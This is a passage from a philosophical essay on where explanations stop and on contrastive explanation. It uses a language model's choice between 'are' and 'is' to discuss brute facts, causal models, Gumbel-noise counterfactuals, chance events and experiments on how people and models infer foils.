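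Their main example is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. An arriving nerve signal makes the inside less negative, which repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore through the cell's membrane. The protein bends, and hairpin-shaped parts move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow into the cell and raise the voltage further, to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

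The account ends with repelling, turning, bending and flowing. Physicists could explain each of these further, but Machamer and colleagues observed in 2000 that biologists rarely went down to the quantum level to explain a chemical bond. They sorted the activities where biologists stop into four kinds: mechanical (turning, bending), electrochemical (attracting, bonding), energetic (diffusion) and electromagnetic (conducting a nerve impulse). In their view, no logical argument explains why these four kinds are special. Scientists in a field come to find certain activities unproblematic, and which activities they accept in this way changes over time.

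An explanation that bottoms out properly can still be false. In 1954, James Watson proposed that amino acids line up to form a protein by dropping into differently shaped holes in RNA. Evidence soon went against the proposal, because RNA in ribosomes, where cells make proteins, was too similar across species to account for such different proteins. According to Machamer and colleagues, the proposal still made protein synthesis intelligible, because it showed how the process might work.

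A stopping place is also different from a gap. Machamer and colleagues call a description a sketch if it is missing steps or if nobody can yet supply its basic parts. A biochemist's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis, for example, showed where the energy came from but had no step that put the amino acids in order.

Someone who calls a plural feature primitive in this sense is mostly describing a field's interests. They mean that people who study verb agreement don't need to look inside the feature, much as they don't need to know how a chip's transistors multiply two numbers. Zhang and Wang's atomic units are primitive in much the same way, since they are atomic only within a chosen explanatory interface. Two researchers could stop explaining at different places without disagreeing about the network. But if neither can say how the feature lowers the score for "is", both explanations are sketches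 with that step missing.

Povich and Craver give a reason for stopping that depends less on anyone's interests. When a nerve cell fires, the change in voltage makes it release chemical messengers. The exact arrangement of ions behind that voltage makes no difference to the release unless it changes the voltage, so an explanation of the release can stop at the voltage.

The same reasoning would justify stopping at a plural feature, but it depends on an assumption about the network that could be false. Suppose Pythia-70m's separate plural latents, such as those for people and for objects, affect the verb only through their combined strength. Then dividing "plural" into narrower latents doesn't help explain why the model outputs "are" rather than "is". The division would matter if the latent for people favoured "are" more than an equally strong latent for objects did. Researchers can test for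 such a difference by changing one latent at a time.

### Brute facts

A chain of explanations might also end at a brute fact, one that has no explanation. In *Explaining Brute Facts*, Barnes (1994) argued that we can test a theory of explanation by what it implies about such facts. He thought that several theories, including one of Lipton's, wrongly imply that every brute fact is a scientific mystery.

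*Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* sets out two kinds of brute fact and Barnes's argument about them. A fact is epistemically brute if it may have an explanation that we don't know, and ontologically brute if it has no explanation. Barnes holds that our understanding has a gap only where there is an explanation we haven't found, so if we know that a fact is ontologically brute, we are missing nothing. He also says that brute facts are "perfectly explainable", since we explain them by stating that they are brute.

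This would stop the regress while keeping its first two premises, because the last fact in the chain would have an explanation too. But it is a strange sort of explanation, since a child who asks why something is so and hears that there is no reason has learned something, but not why. The view also gives every fact an explanation, which leaves little point in calling any of them brute.

Ludwig Fahrbach took a different view in 2005. He imagined a man called Smith who wants an explanation of some fact and learns that it has none. Fahrbach thought that learning this closes the gap in Smith's understanding, even though Smith has gained no explanation. If Smith also learned everything else about the fact and its place in nature, he would understand it completely. This view amounts to rejecting the second premise, since Smith would understand a fact without having an explanation of it.

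*Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* objects to both views by distinguishing two senses of "understanding": understanding the world better, which happens whenever we replace a false belief with knowledge, and understanding why something is so. Smith improves in the first sense because he used to think that the fact had an explanation and now knows that it doesn't, but this gives him no understanding of why the fact holds. This objection seems right, and we lose little by accepting it if Lipton is also right that a brute fact can explain other facts without being explained itself.

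Calling a plural feature ontologically brute means claiming that nothing explains it, which is almost certainly false. Earlier steps in the network explain why the feature was active on a given prompt, and training explains why the network has it. Even the random initial weights usually came from a program that would produce the same weights again from the same starting number. So anyone who calls a feature brute can reasonably mean only that they don't know its explanation.

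People may call a feature brute when they mean that it has no parts. That would rule out a constitutive explanation of the feature but not an etiological one, since its history in training could still explain it completely. It is also hard to show that a feature has no parts, because attempts to divide it could fail either because it is atomic or because our tools are too weak.

### Fundamental facts that have explanations

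Metaphysicians have usually treated fundamental facts as brute, meaning that they have no explanation. On the usual view, nothing grounds a fundamental fact. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first, as a rose is red in virtue of being scarlet. McKenzie (2017), in *Against Brute Fundamentalism*, objects that physicists try to explain why the fundamental kinds of thing are as they are, and argues that they can give at least a partial explanation. A partial explanation, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, accounts for why something of a certain general sort happened, but not for why that particular thing did.

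McKenzie counts this as a metaphysical explanation because it relies partly on claims about the essential nature of the kinds involved. *How (Not) to Argue Against Brute Fundamentalism* (2019) replies that the case for calling it metaphysical fails, and that there are principled reasons to doubt whether partial explanations explain anything. Giannotti's *Brutalist fundamentalism* (2022) distinguishes a radical position, on which fundamental facts have no grounds at all, from a moderate one, on which some of them have partial grounds.

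Partial explanation fits trained features well. Since English verbs agree with their subjects, we should expect a model trained on English to develop some way of representing grammatical number. But verb agreement doesn't explain why Pythia-70m uses one particular direction rather than another, which presumably depends on the random initial weights and the order of the training text.

The doubt about partial explanations seems weaker here, because adding a foil (the alternative to the fact being explained) shows what they explain. Training on English explains why a model represents grammatical number rather than ignoring it, but not why it uses one direction rather than another. So a partial explanation of a specific fact can be a full answer to a less specific question. Whether the explanation is metaphysical matters less here, since a feature's history in training is causal.

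Someone who calls a plural feature fundamental but explainable therefore predicts that other networks trained on similar text will also develop a way of marking the plural, even if they start from different random weights and end up with different directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results give this some support, since all three of their models had plural latents. But the models did not all divide the plural in the same way, so the explanation may cover why a plural representation exists but not how it is divided.

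### Explanations with an empty base

Kappes questions the assumption that explaining a fact always takes a further fact. He divides an explanation into three parts: the base, which contains the reasons; the result, which is what we want to explain; and the link, which connects them. If a ball breaks a window, someone's throwing the ball is in the base, the broken window is the result, and a causal connection or law of nature is the link. In an empty-base explanation, the link explains the result without any reasons:

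| | Ordinary explanation | Empty-base explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | P | nothing |
| Link | it is a law that if P, then Q | it is a law that Q |
| Result | Q | Q |

To see how this could work, we have to separate links from reasons. Kappes uses an example from the philosopher Bradford Skow, in which a rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because someone dropped it from one metre. The law connecting speed to height, s = √(2dg), where d is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, is a link. It explains why the drop is a reason for that speed, but it is not a second reason for the speed.

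Kappes next turns to logic to show that a link can work with nothing in the base. Most arguments need premises as well as rules of inference, but some conclusions follow from the rules alone. For example, to prove that if it is raining then it is raining, we suppose that it is raining, infer from this that it is raining, and drop the supposition, which leaves the proof with no premises.

Kit Fine gave a similar example for grounding in 2012. The facts A and B ground "A and B", and the same rule covers a conjunction of any length. A conjunction with no members is true, because it has no false member, and by this rule it is grounded in zero facts. Fine calls such a fact zero-grounded, which is different from ungrounded.

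Kappes explains the difference between brute facts and empty-base facts with a metaphor adapted from Fine and Jon Litland. In it, a machine takes in truths and produces the truths that they explain. The machine never produces a brute fact, whatever we put in, but it produces an empty-base fact when we put in nothing.

If explanations with an empty base exist, a chain of reasons can end without leaving any reason in it unexplained. But Kappes admits that we may still ask why the link holds. For example, if it is a law of nature that space-time exists (one of his candidates), we will want to know why that is a law.

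Critics also doubt that links and reasons are as separate as Kappes needs them to be. Marc Lange thinks that whether we count a law among the reasons depends on context and convenience. If so, we can move the law into the base, which is then no longer empty. Kappes replies that if the link were always a reason, we would need another link to connect it to the result, and that link would also be a reason needing its own link, and so on forever. This is a good argument against treating every link as a reason, but it doesn't show that any explanation has an empty base. His clearest examples also come from logic and metaphysics. It is much harder to see how a causal explanation could do without causes, and he treats that as a separate question.

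In a language model, the closest thing to a fact with an empty-base explanation may be that the next-word probabilities add up to one. The formula that turns logits into probabilities guarantees this for any prompt and any weights, and arguably explains it alone. An empty-base explanation is the wrong kind for a plural feature, because the model learns that feature in training. Such an explanation would require the model's design to guarantee the feature before training as well as after.

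### When nobody can ask "why?" again

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of opaque systems understandable to people, have also run into the regress. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of the field by Gilpin and colleagues, suggests that we have answered a "why" question when we can no longer keep asking why.

Taken literally, this test is even more demanding than the first premise of the regress argument, which lets an explaining fact have a further explanation as long as we know it. The test doesn't allow any further question. By this standard, the moon's equal periods of rotation and orbit don't explain why we see only one side, and neither do the tides, because we can ask why gravity raises tides. As Lipton points out, we can sensibly ask "why?" of almost any answer, so almost no why-question would have an answer that passes the test.

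Gilpin and colleagues might mean that people stop asking when they are satisfied. Explanation would then bottom out for one person rather than for a whole field. But satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer is good. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

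A third reading is that we can no longer ask the *same* question. Once we know why the model wrote "are" rather than "is", we can ask why its plural feature was active rather than inactive, but that question has a new fact and a new foil. This reading is consistent with Lipton's reply, and it lets a chain stop after one step. But it is much less useful as a test, because we need some other way, such as Lipton's difference condition, to tell whether the first answer was right.

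### Explaining one model with another

Afroogh and colleagues argue that a common method in explainable AI defeats itself. The method explains an opaque model, M₁, by building a simpler model, M₂, that imitates it. M₂ is the proxy. They define a set P that contains every imperfect proxy:

P = {M₂ | M₂ does not completely and faithfully match M₁}

A proxy M₂ for M₁ is complete if, for everything in M₁, something in M₂ represents how it works in enough detail. The proxy is faithful if its internal process is approximately the same as M₁'s.

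Afroogh and colleagues argue that the proxy method either leads to an infinite regress or makes itself unnecessary. If M₂ is in P, the relationship between M₂ and M₁ remains opaque, so we need a third model, M₃, to explain it. If M₃ is also imperfect, we need M₄, and so on. If M₃ is perfect, it makes all the models interpretable, and we no longer need the proxy method. If M₂ is not in P, it explains M₁ completely, so M₁ is no longer opaque and the proxy is superfluous.

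The first horn relies on the step from "imperfect" to "opaque". One reason to accept this step would be that a proxy can't explain anything until something else has explained why it matches M₁. But Lipton rejects the corresponding premise about facts. This reasoning also resembles the regress that Kappes uses against treating links as reasons, since M₃ serves only to explain the connection between the other two models.

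There is a better reason to worry about an imperfect proxy, which is that we may not know where it goes wrong. Lipton's reply doesn't remove this worry, because he still requires us to know the fact that does the explaining. But what we need here is evidence, and a test can provide it without a third model. We can compare the two models on new inputs, or change something inside M₁ and see whether it responds as the proxy predicts. A sparse autoencoder is an imperfect proxy by the definition above, since it leaves out some of the activations. Researchers can measure how much it leaves out, and can check whether the missing part affects the choice between "are" and "is". (Afroogh and colleagues aim their argument at explanations meant to win users' trust, and they accept technical research on a model's internals as legitimate.)

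The second horn depends on how Afroogh and colleagues define an opaque model, not on Lipton's premise. By their definition, a model stops being opaque once someone has explained it fully, so a perfect proxy leaves nothing more to explain. This hardly counts against the proxy, just as it hardly counts against a medicine that a cured patient no longer needs it. A perfect proxy might also remain useful. Programmers read a program's source code because it is easier to follow than the compiled version, even though both do the same work.

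Afroogh and colleagues compare the dilemma to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The proxy dilemma involves no such contradiction, since M₂ can be either in P or outside it. The worst result is an endless task or a redundant model.

Their practical evidence, an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is more worrying than the paradox. An explanation method gave almost the same explanation for labeling a picture of a dog "husky" as for labeling it "flute". Even if the explanation was accurate in other ways, it could not show why the model answered "husky" rather than "flute".

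## Contrast and stopping points in causal models

An explanation that is the same for "husky" and "flute" omits the foil, the alternative with which the output is contrasted. A structural causal model can represent the foil because it covers what would have happened as well as what did. The model consists of variables and equations. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. Exogenous variables have no equation, and their values come from outside the model.

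Here is a small model of the choice between "are" and "is", with four endogenous variables and made-up numbers:

| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of the subject (1 for "keys", 0 for "key") | N = U |
| F | plural feature (1 if active, 0 if not) | F = N |
| D | logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | D = W × F − 1.3 |
| O | output | "are" if D > 0, otherwise "is" |

The exogenous variables are U (the noun someone typed) and W (a weight of 2.6 that sets how strongly the feature favours "are"). If the noun is "keys", N and F are 1, D is 1.3 and the output is "are". If it is "key", D is −1.3 and the output is "is", so the singular is the default.

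To find out what the network would have output with the feature off, we replace the equation for F with F = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. D falls to −1.3 and the output becomes "is". Replacing an equation this way is called an intervention.

### Miller's two questions

Miller's 2020 paper *Contrastive Explanation* starts from a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An endogenous variable's value is an actual cause of an event if the variable has that value, the event occurs, and the event would not have occurred had the variable taken some other value, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values. If preventing the event requires changing several variables at once, their values together are the actual cause, provided that no smaller subset would do, and each value is a partial cause.

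To answer "why P rather than Q?", Miller looks for a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is one or more variables, that meets five conditions:

1. X = x is a partial cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. Under some intervention on the model, X = y would be a partial cause of Q.
4. The two halves of the pair have no value in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth condition is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition. For "are" rather than "is", the definition gives three pairs:

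⟨N = 1, N = 0⟩, ⟨F = 1, F = 0⟩ and ⟨D = 1.3, D = −1.3⟩

We can say that the network wrote "are" because the subject was plural rather than singular, because the feature was on rather than off, or because the logit difference was positive rather than negative, and the definition doesn't rank these explanations.

The fourth condition matters more when the fact and foil share some of their causes. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of small animals by their features. It calls one a bee rather than a fly because the animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The animal's six legs and five eyes also contributed to the label "bee", but a fly has those too, so the explanation leaves them out. If we added tense to the verb model, it would likewise drop out of the answer to "why 'are' rather than 'is'?"

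Lipton left the "corresponding" event undefined. Miller uses a different value of the same variable for this event, which is clear but changes what counts as an explanation in some cases. Suppose both Monash and Oxford invite Lewis, who goes to Monash whenever it invites him and otherwise accepts an invitation from Oxford. Without the Monash invitation he would have gone to Oxford, so the Monash invitation meets all five of Miller's conditions. It fails Lipton's condition because Oxford also invited him.

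Miller's other question is "why P but Q?", where P happened in one situation and Q in another. For example, someone might ask why the network wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" but "is" after "The key to the cabinet". Here X = x must be a partial cause of P in the first situation, and X = y a partial cause of Q in the second. The three pairs are the same as before, but the alternative comes from an actual second run, so nobody has to imagine it.

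The two situations can also involve different networks, and the answer may then cite a changed equation. Early in training, the models that Yao and colleagues studied preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. In the small model, this corresponds to the equation D = −1.3, with no F term. If an early version writes "is" after "keys" and a later one writes "are", the answer is that the equation for D has changed. Miller also allows P and Q to be the same event, so we can ask why a network still writes "are" after the way it computes that verb has changed.

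### What the questioner already knows

Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which also depends on what the questioner knows. The questioner must already accept that P happened and Q did not. The pair offered as an explanation must be a contrastive cause in every situation the questioner considers possible in which X = x, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. The questioner must also be unsure of the pair beforehand.

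Oddly, this last requirement of Miller's definition means that "because the subject was plural" doesn't explain the output "are" to someone who knows the equations and the weight, since they can already work out from the output that the subject was plural. Miller accepts a similar result in an example about a planning program. But the definition would also rule out the self-evidencing explanations that Lipton accepted, such as explaining a galaxy's redder light by its movement, which astronomers infer from that light. The definition seems better as a test of whether an answer is worth giving than of whether it explains.

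Most people who ask about a language model can read the prompt but don't know the equations. For these people, Miller's more general definition applies, which lets an explanation include a statement about how the model works. "Because the subject was plural" is useful to them mainly because they learn from it that the network matches verbs to subjects.

### Where the equations stop

In these definitions, only endogenous variables can be causes. If we ask why F was 1 rather than 0, the answer is that N was 1 rather than 0. If we then ask why N was 1, the model contains no cause we can cite, because N depends only on U, which is exogenous. The explanation stops there because whoever wrote the model chose to take the prompt as given.

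In a causal model whose equations contain no cycles, each "why?" leads to an earlier variable, so the chain must end if the model is finite. But a language model can write text of any length, so a causal model of it with one variable per token needs infinitely many variables. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) therefore require the order of the variables to be well-founded, which means that no sequence of earlier and earlier variables goes on forever. The thousandth token has only 999 tokens before it, so a chain of whys that starts there still ends.

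This proves that a model can explain every variable that has a cause in it without an endless regress or a circle. It doesn't prove that explanations of the real world end, because the definition excludes models with an endless past. It also doesn't show that an exogenous variable is a brute fact, since we know only that the model has no equation for it.

Researchers put the boundary in different places even for the same kind of network. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat the prompt as exogenous and build the weights into an equation, so the weights are not variables. Ravfogel and colleagues make the weights endogenous but fix their values. This lets them ask what a network with edited weights would have written, but the weights have no causes in their model.

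To reopen the chain, we need an equation for the weight. Let A be 1 if verbs agree with their subjects in the training text and 0 if they don't:

A = V
W = 2.6 if A = 1, otherwise 0

W is now endogenous, and V, the choice of training text, is exogenous. We can explain why W is 2.6 rather than 0 by saying that the training text had agreement. We can't use this causal model to explain why the text had agreement, because V is the new boundary.

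Moving the boundary also adds answers to the original question. If W had been 0, D would have been −1.3 and the network would have written "is" after "keys", so ⟨W = 2.6, W = 0⟩ and ⟨A = 1, A = 0⟩ are now contrastive causes of "are" rather than "is". They don't answer "why 'are' here but 'is' there?", because both runs used the same weights. A researcher who compares two prompts on one network can therefore leave its training out of the answer, wherever the boundary is, but someone who asks about one output and an imagined foil gets a longer list of causes as the causal model grows.

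None of this settles whether a plural feature has parts. F is a single variable because the table has one row for it. The definitions would work just as well if we replaced F with one variable for people and another for objects.

### Sampling as added noise

So far, the network has always written the word with the higher logit. In practice, software often draws the word at random. With a logit difference of 1.3, a draw restricted to the two verbs gives "is" with probability 1/(1 + e^1.3), or about 21%. If the draw gives "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the equations above can't explain it, because they give "are".

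Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. solve this by treating the draw as an equation with a random input. The software adds a separate random number G to each word's logit and picks the word with the largest total. If the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each word's chance of being picked exactly equals its probability under the model.

For example, if "are" has a logit of 14.2 and a random draw of 0.2, its total is 14.4. If "is" has a logit of 12.9 and a random draw of 1.9, its total is 14.8, so the network outputs "is".

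To see why the probabilities come out right, we need one property of Gumbel noise: the chance that a word with logit ℓ gets a total below x is exp(−e^(ℓ − x)). "Are" wins if its total is some number x and the total for "is" is lower. Adding up over every possible x gives:

p(are) = ∫ e^(14.2 − x) exp(−e^(14.2 − x)) exp(−e^(12.9 − x)) dx

The first two factors are the probability density of the total for "are", and the third is the chance that "is" falls below it. If we write Z for e^14.2 + e^12.9 and substitute t = e^(−x), this becomes:

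p(are) = e^14.2 ∫₀^∞ e^(−Zt) dt = e^14.2 / Z ≈ 0.79

This is the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities. The same proof works for a whole vocabulary.

Once we know the noise, the word is certain. Let R be the noise for "is" minus the noise for "are", so that the network writes "is" whenever R is greater than D. In the example, R is 1.7 and D is 1.3. If we make R an endogenous variable, Miller's definition allows two kinds of answer to "why 'is' rather than 'are'?" One is that the noise favoured "is" by 1.7 rather than, say, 1. The other is that "are" led by only 1.3 rather than, say, 2. The plural subject isn't an answer, since the network would also have written "is" after "key".

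The noise usually has a cause too. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator and later use it to reproduce the same noise. On an ordinary computer, then, the noise is exogenous only if we leave the generator out of the model.

### What the same noise would have produced

Replaying the noise shows that when the network writes "are" after a plural subject, the output doesn't always depend on the subject being plural. After "keys", the network writes "are" if R is below 1.3, which happens in 79% of runs. After "key", it writes "are" only if R is below −1.3, which happens in 21%. So in about 27% of the runs that produced "are" after "keys" (21 out of 79), the same noise would also have produced "are" after "key". Even in these runs, the plural subject made "are" more likely.

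Researchers already use replayed noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that records the noise behind a piece of simulated student writing, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a similar piece at a different level. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from finished sentences to noise that could have produced them. They did this for 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL, an older language model, had placed the Louvre in Paris. After they edited the model's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, 54.6% of the replayed sentences mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. The replays often changed unrelated details as well.

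The result of a replay depends on how the software samples, even among methods that give the same probabilities. One common method divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one word's probability, and picks the word whose segment contains a random point. Suppose "are" has 51%, "were" 35% and "is" 14%, in that order, and the point is 0.53, so the network writes "were". If a different prompt had raised "are" to 55% and "were" to 40%, the same point would have fallen on "are", even though "were" gained proportionally more. If "were" had come first on the line, any point that originally fell on it would still do so.

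Gumbel noise avoids this because it is counterfactually stable, meaning that the output can change to another word only if that word's probability rises relative to the original word's. With just two words, any stable method gives the figure of 27%, but stable methods can disagree when there are more. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice if the sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every logit and takes the largest total, but a sampler needn't work that way. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that these replays always favour the word that the model actually wrote. So a claim about what the network would have written "with the same luck" is partly about its sampler.

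### Explaining a chance outcome

Now suppose the random numbers come from a quantum device and nothing determines them. Can we still explain why the network wrote "are" rather than "is"?

*The Explanation of Chance Events* (1999) describes Lewis's dilemma about such events. If they have no explanation, we have to give up many everyday explanations, because chance may play a part in almost everything. If they do have one, we seem to have misunderstood what chance is. Lewis's solution was to separate plain questions from contrastive ones. We can explain why a chance event happened by describing its causal history, but we can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative, because the alternative would have had the same history. The network could have written "is" instead of "are" with the same prompt, weights and logits. For Lewis, this holds whatever the odds, even if "are" had a 79%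 chance.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of position "an untenable compromise". He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain them contrastively. By his probability test, the plural subject in the small model is relevant to the contrast because, given that the output is one of the two verbs, it raises the probability of "are" from 21% to 79%.

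Lewis and Hitchcock disagree partly because they compare different things. Lewis compares two possible results of the same run, which share a history. Hitchcock compares probabilities between runs with a plural subject and runs without one, and those runs have different histories. But they still disagree about the single run, where Lewis requires a difference in its history and Hitchcock requires only something that changes the odds.

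In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober objects that Hitchcock's condition is too weak. The plural subject also lowers the probability of "is" from 79% to 21%, so by Hitchcock's test it is just as relevant to "why 'is' rather than 'are'?" when the network happens to write "is". Sober thinks this kind of relevance isn't enough to explain the contrast. He requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to describe what caused P and prevented Q, and to make P more probable than Q.

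Sober's example is an urn with four red balls for every green one. If someone draws 1,000 times and gets 795 red balls and 205 green ones, the contents of the urn explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red. They do explain why a green ball was green rather than purple, since the urn had no purple balls. By the same rule, the logits explain why a network wrote "are" rather than "is" in the 79% of cases where it did, but they don't explain the other 21%.

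Sober's rule fits the intuition that a plural subject can't explain a singular verb. Its requirement that the fact be more probable than the alternative is harder to accept. If a change to the prompt raised the probability of "are" from 5% to 40%, and the network then wrote "are", most people would probably mention the change. Under Sober's rule, the change can't explain why the network wrote "are" rather than "is", because "is" was still more likely. Sober does suggest that the strength of a contrastive explanation could depend on the gap between the two probabilities, but only when the fact is more probable.

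Hicks and Wilson argue that a chance outcome is explained by the set-up that produced it. The chances are not part of that explanation, though they help explain how the set-up produces its outcomes. On this view, an explanation of why the network wrote "are" should cite the prompt and weights, not the 79% chance of "are". This doesn't settle the dispute about foils, since the same set-up can produce either verb. Elzein, writing about free will, describes "a significant controversy" over whether contrastive explanations need determinism.

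An account that includes the Gumbel noise is deterministic. Sober argues that a true deterministic theory explains every such contrast, so this account would explain the 21% of cases as well as the 79%. But it requires a separate explanation for each run, with that run's noise, whereas the logits give one account of all the runs. Sober counts both detail and unification as virtues of an explanation.

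This also works only if the noise is real. If the quantum device supplies a number for each word and the software adds it to the logit, the noise is an earlier event that made the difference, and even Lewis could cite it. He would then say that nothing explains why the noise was 1.7 rather than 1. If a physical process instead picked the word directly with the right probabilities, there would be no such numbers, and the noise in the equation would only describe the chance.

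## Experiments on which alternative people have in mind

Lipton's and Miller's definitions start from a given foil. Most people who ask "why?" don't supply one, so whoever answers has to infer it. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) introduces the problem with Willie Sutton's answer about robbing banks. The question fits two foils equally well, but we can infer Sutton's from his answer and recognise that the questioner had the other in mind.

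People can also use "why" to ask for either a purpose or a mechanism, an ambiguity that van Fraassen's relevance relation was meant to capture. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, found that people expect a purpose for questions about animals or artifacts, and a "how" answer for questions about natural, non-living things. A language model is an artifact, so some people may hear "why did it write 'are'?" as a question about purpose, though the study didn't test this.

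### How listeners infer the foil

People often ask "why?" because something surprised them, so one natural guess is that the foil is whatever they expected. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, built a mathematical model of an explainer who reasons this way. Alice is leading Bob to a convenience store when he asks why they are going this way. She considers each picture m of the town that Bob might have in his head, and updates her beliefs with Bayes' rule:

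p(m | Bob asks) ∝ p(Bob asks | m) × p(m)

Bob is likely to ask a question if m makes Alice's route surprising, and very unlikely to ask one otherwise. Alice also learns from the questions he doesn't ask. She then picks the statements that will best reduce his surprise, now and later in the walk, with a penalty for length and another for telling him things he already knows.

Chandra and colleagues asked 100 people to choose Alice's explanations in 15 scenarios. The model's predictions fitted their choices well (r² = 0.88). The fit was almost as good (0.86) when Alice assumed that Bob expected an ordinary trip and inferred nothing from his questions. Removing the penalty for telling Bob what he already knew reduced the fit to 0.51. The results are good evidence that people avoid redundant answers, but only weak evidence that they use the question to work out what the questioner believes.

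Besch and Gerstenberg asked people about the foil directly. They wrote 15 vignettes, with three versions of each of five short scenarios. In one, Frank wants cooler air but Sally doesn't. The air conditioning would work better than opening the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The possible foils are that Frank opens it, that Sally doesn't open it, and that Sally turns on the air conditioning.

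They divided 200 people into four groups. Everyone read all 15 vignettes, but each group answered a different question:

| Group | People | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | 51 | What did the questioner mean? |
| Prior expectation | 49 | What do you think could happen next? |
| Closeness | 48 | What do you think is closest to what happened? |
| Hindsight expectation | 52 | What do you think could have happened instead? |

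The prior-expectation group answered without knowing what Sally did. The other three groups knew that she had opened the window.

Besch and Gerstenberg compared the groups by running a linear regression on the percentage of people who chose each option, and by using each group's answers as a forecast. If 70% of the hindsight group chose the air conditioning, the forecast was that roughly 70% of the foil group would too. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices, then subtracted the score for giving each of the three options an equal chance, so a positive number means the forecast beat guessing.

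| Judgement | Correlation with chosen foil | Variation explained | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | 0.58 | 33% | −104 |
| Closeness | 0.62 | 37% | +50 |
| Hindsight expectation | 0.82 | 67% | +139 |

Hindsight expectation was the best predictor on every measure, and adding the other two judgements only raised the variation explained from 67% to 72%. Besch and Gerstenberg think learning what happened changes which alternatives stand out. Before Sally acts, we have little reason to expect her to cool the room at all. Once she opens the window, we can infer that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour. We then need to explain why she used the window rather than the air conditioning.

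This is plausible, but the hindsight question is very close to the foil question. Asking what could have happened instead is almost asking for a foil, so some of the correlation may come from putting the same question in two ways. The hindsight group also gave their own opinions, not the questioner's. Since the foil group had instructions to assume that the questioner knew what they knew, they could have consulted their own expectations without thinking about anyone else's. And the questioner was fictional, so there was no true foil to get right. The experiment measured which foil listeners settle on, not how often they understand a real questioner. (In conversation they would also have the speaker's stress to go on, as Besch and Gerstenberg point out.)

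### Language models on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes and questions to four language models. They drew 50 answers from each model for every question and vignette, and restricted each answer to a single letter.

| | Foil choices explained by own hindsight answers | Forecast score | Agreed with people's most common foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | +139 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | −443 | 10 of 15 |
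| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | −281 | 12 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | −327 | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | −1,757 | 5 of 15 |

Picking at random would match people's favourite foil in 5 of the 15 vignettes on average, so Qwen did no better than chance. Prior expectation weakly predicted the foils that GPT-5.2 and Llama chose (12% and 11% of the variation), but did not reliably predict the other two models' choices. Closeness did not predict any model's choices in the way it predicted people's, and Mistral tended not to pick the foils it had rated closest to what happened.

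Besch and Gerstenberg compare each model's foil choices with its own expectations and call the link inconsistent. If a model answers that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning instead, we would expect it to choose the air conditioning as the foil. GPT-5.2 and Llama tended to do this, Mistral did so more weakly, and Qwen didn't. But on the forecast test, every model's hindsight answers predicted its own foil choices worse than guessing did. The two tests can give different results because the logarithmic score heavily penalises a forecast that gives almost no chance to an option the model then chooses. A few such vignettes can outweigh a general trend in the right direction.

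"Inconsistent" doesn't mean that a model contradicted itself within a conversation, since it received each question separately, without access to the others. It also doesn't mean that the model chose strange foils. Llama agreed with people on most vignettes, even though its hindsight answers were a poor guide to its choices.

Besch and Gerstenberg also say that the models follow likely sequences of words, which overlap with human patterns "without being functionally grounded in them". Multiple-choice answers can't establish this, because they don't show how the models produced them. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing. GPT-5.2, the newest of the four, dates from 2025, so current models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg's advice that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot "why?" is sensible in any case.

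### When the explainer picks the foil

An explainer who can't tell which foil someone means could cover all of them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When a question states no foil, the answer includes every reason that would help explain the choice over at least one possible foil. This makes answers longer. In one example, an agent fetching coffee has six reasons for getting its own staff card, but only two are needed to explain why it did so instead of getting a colleague's card: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

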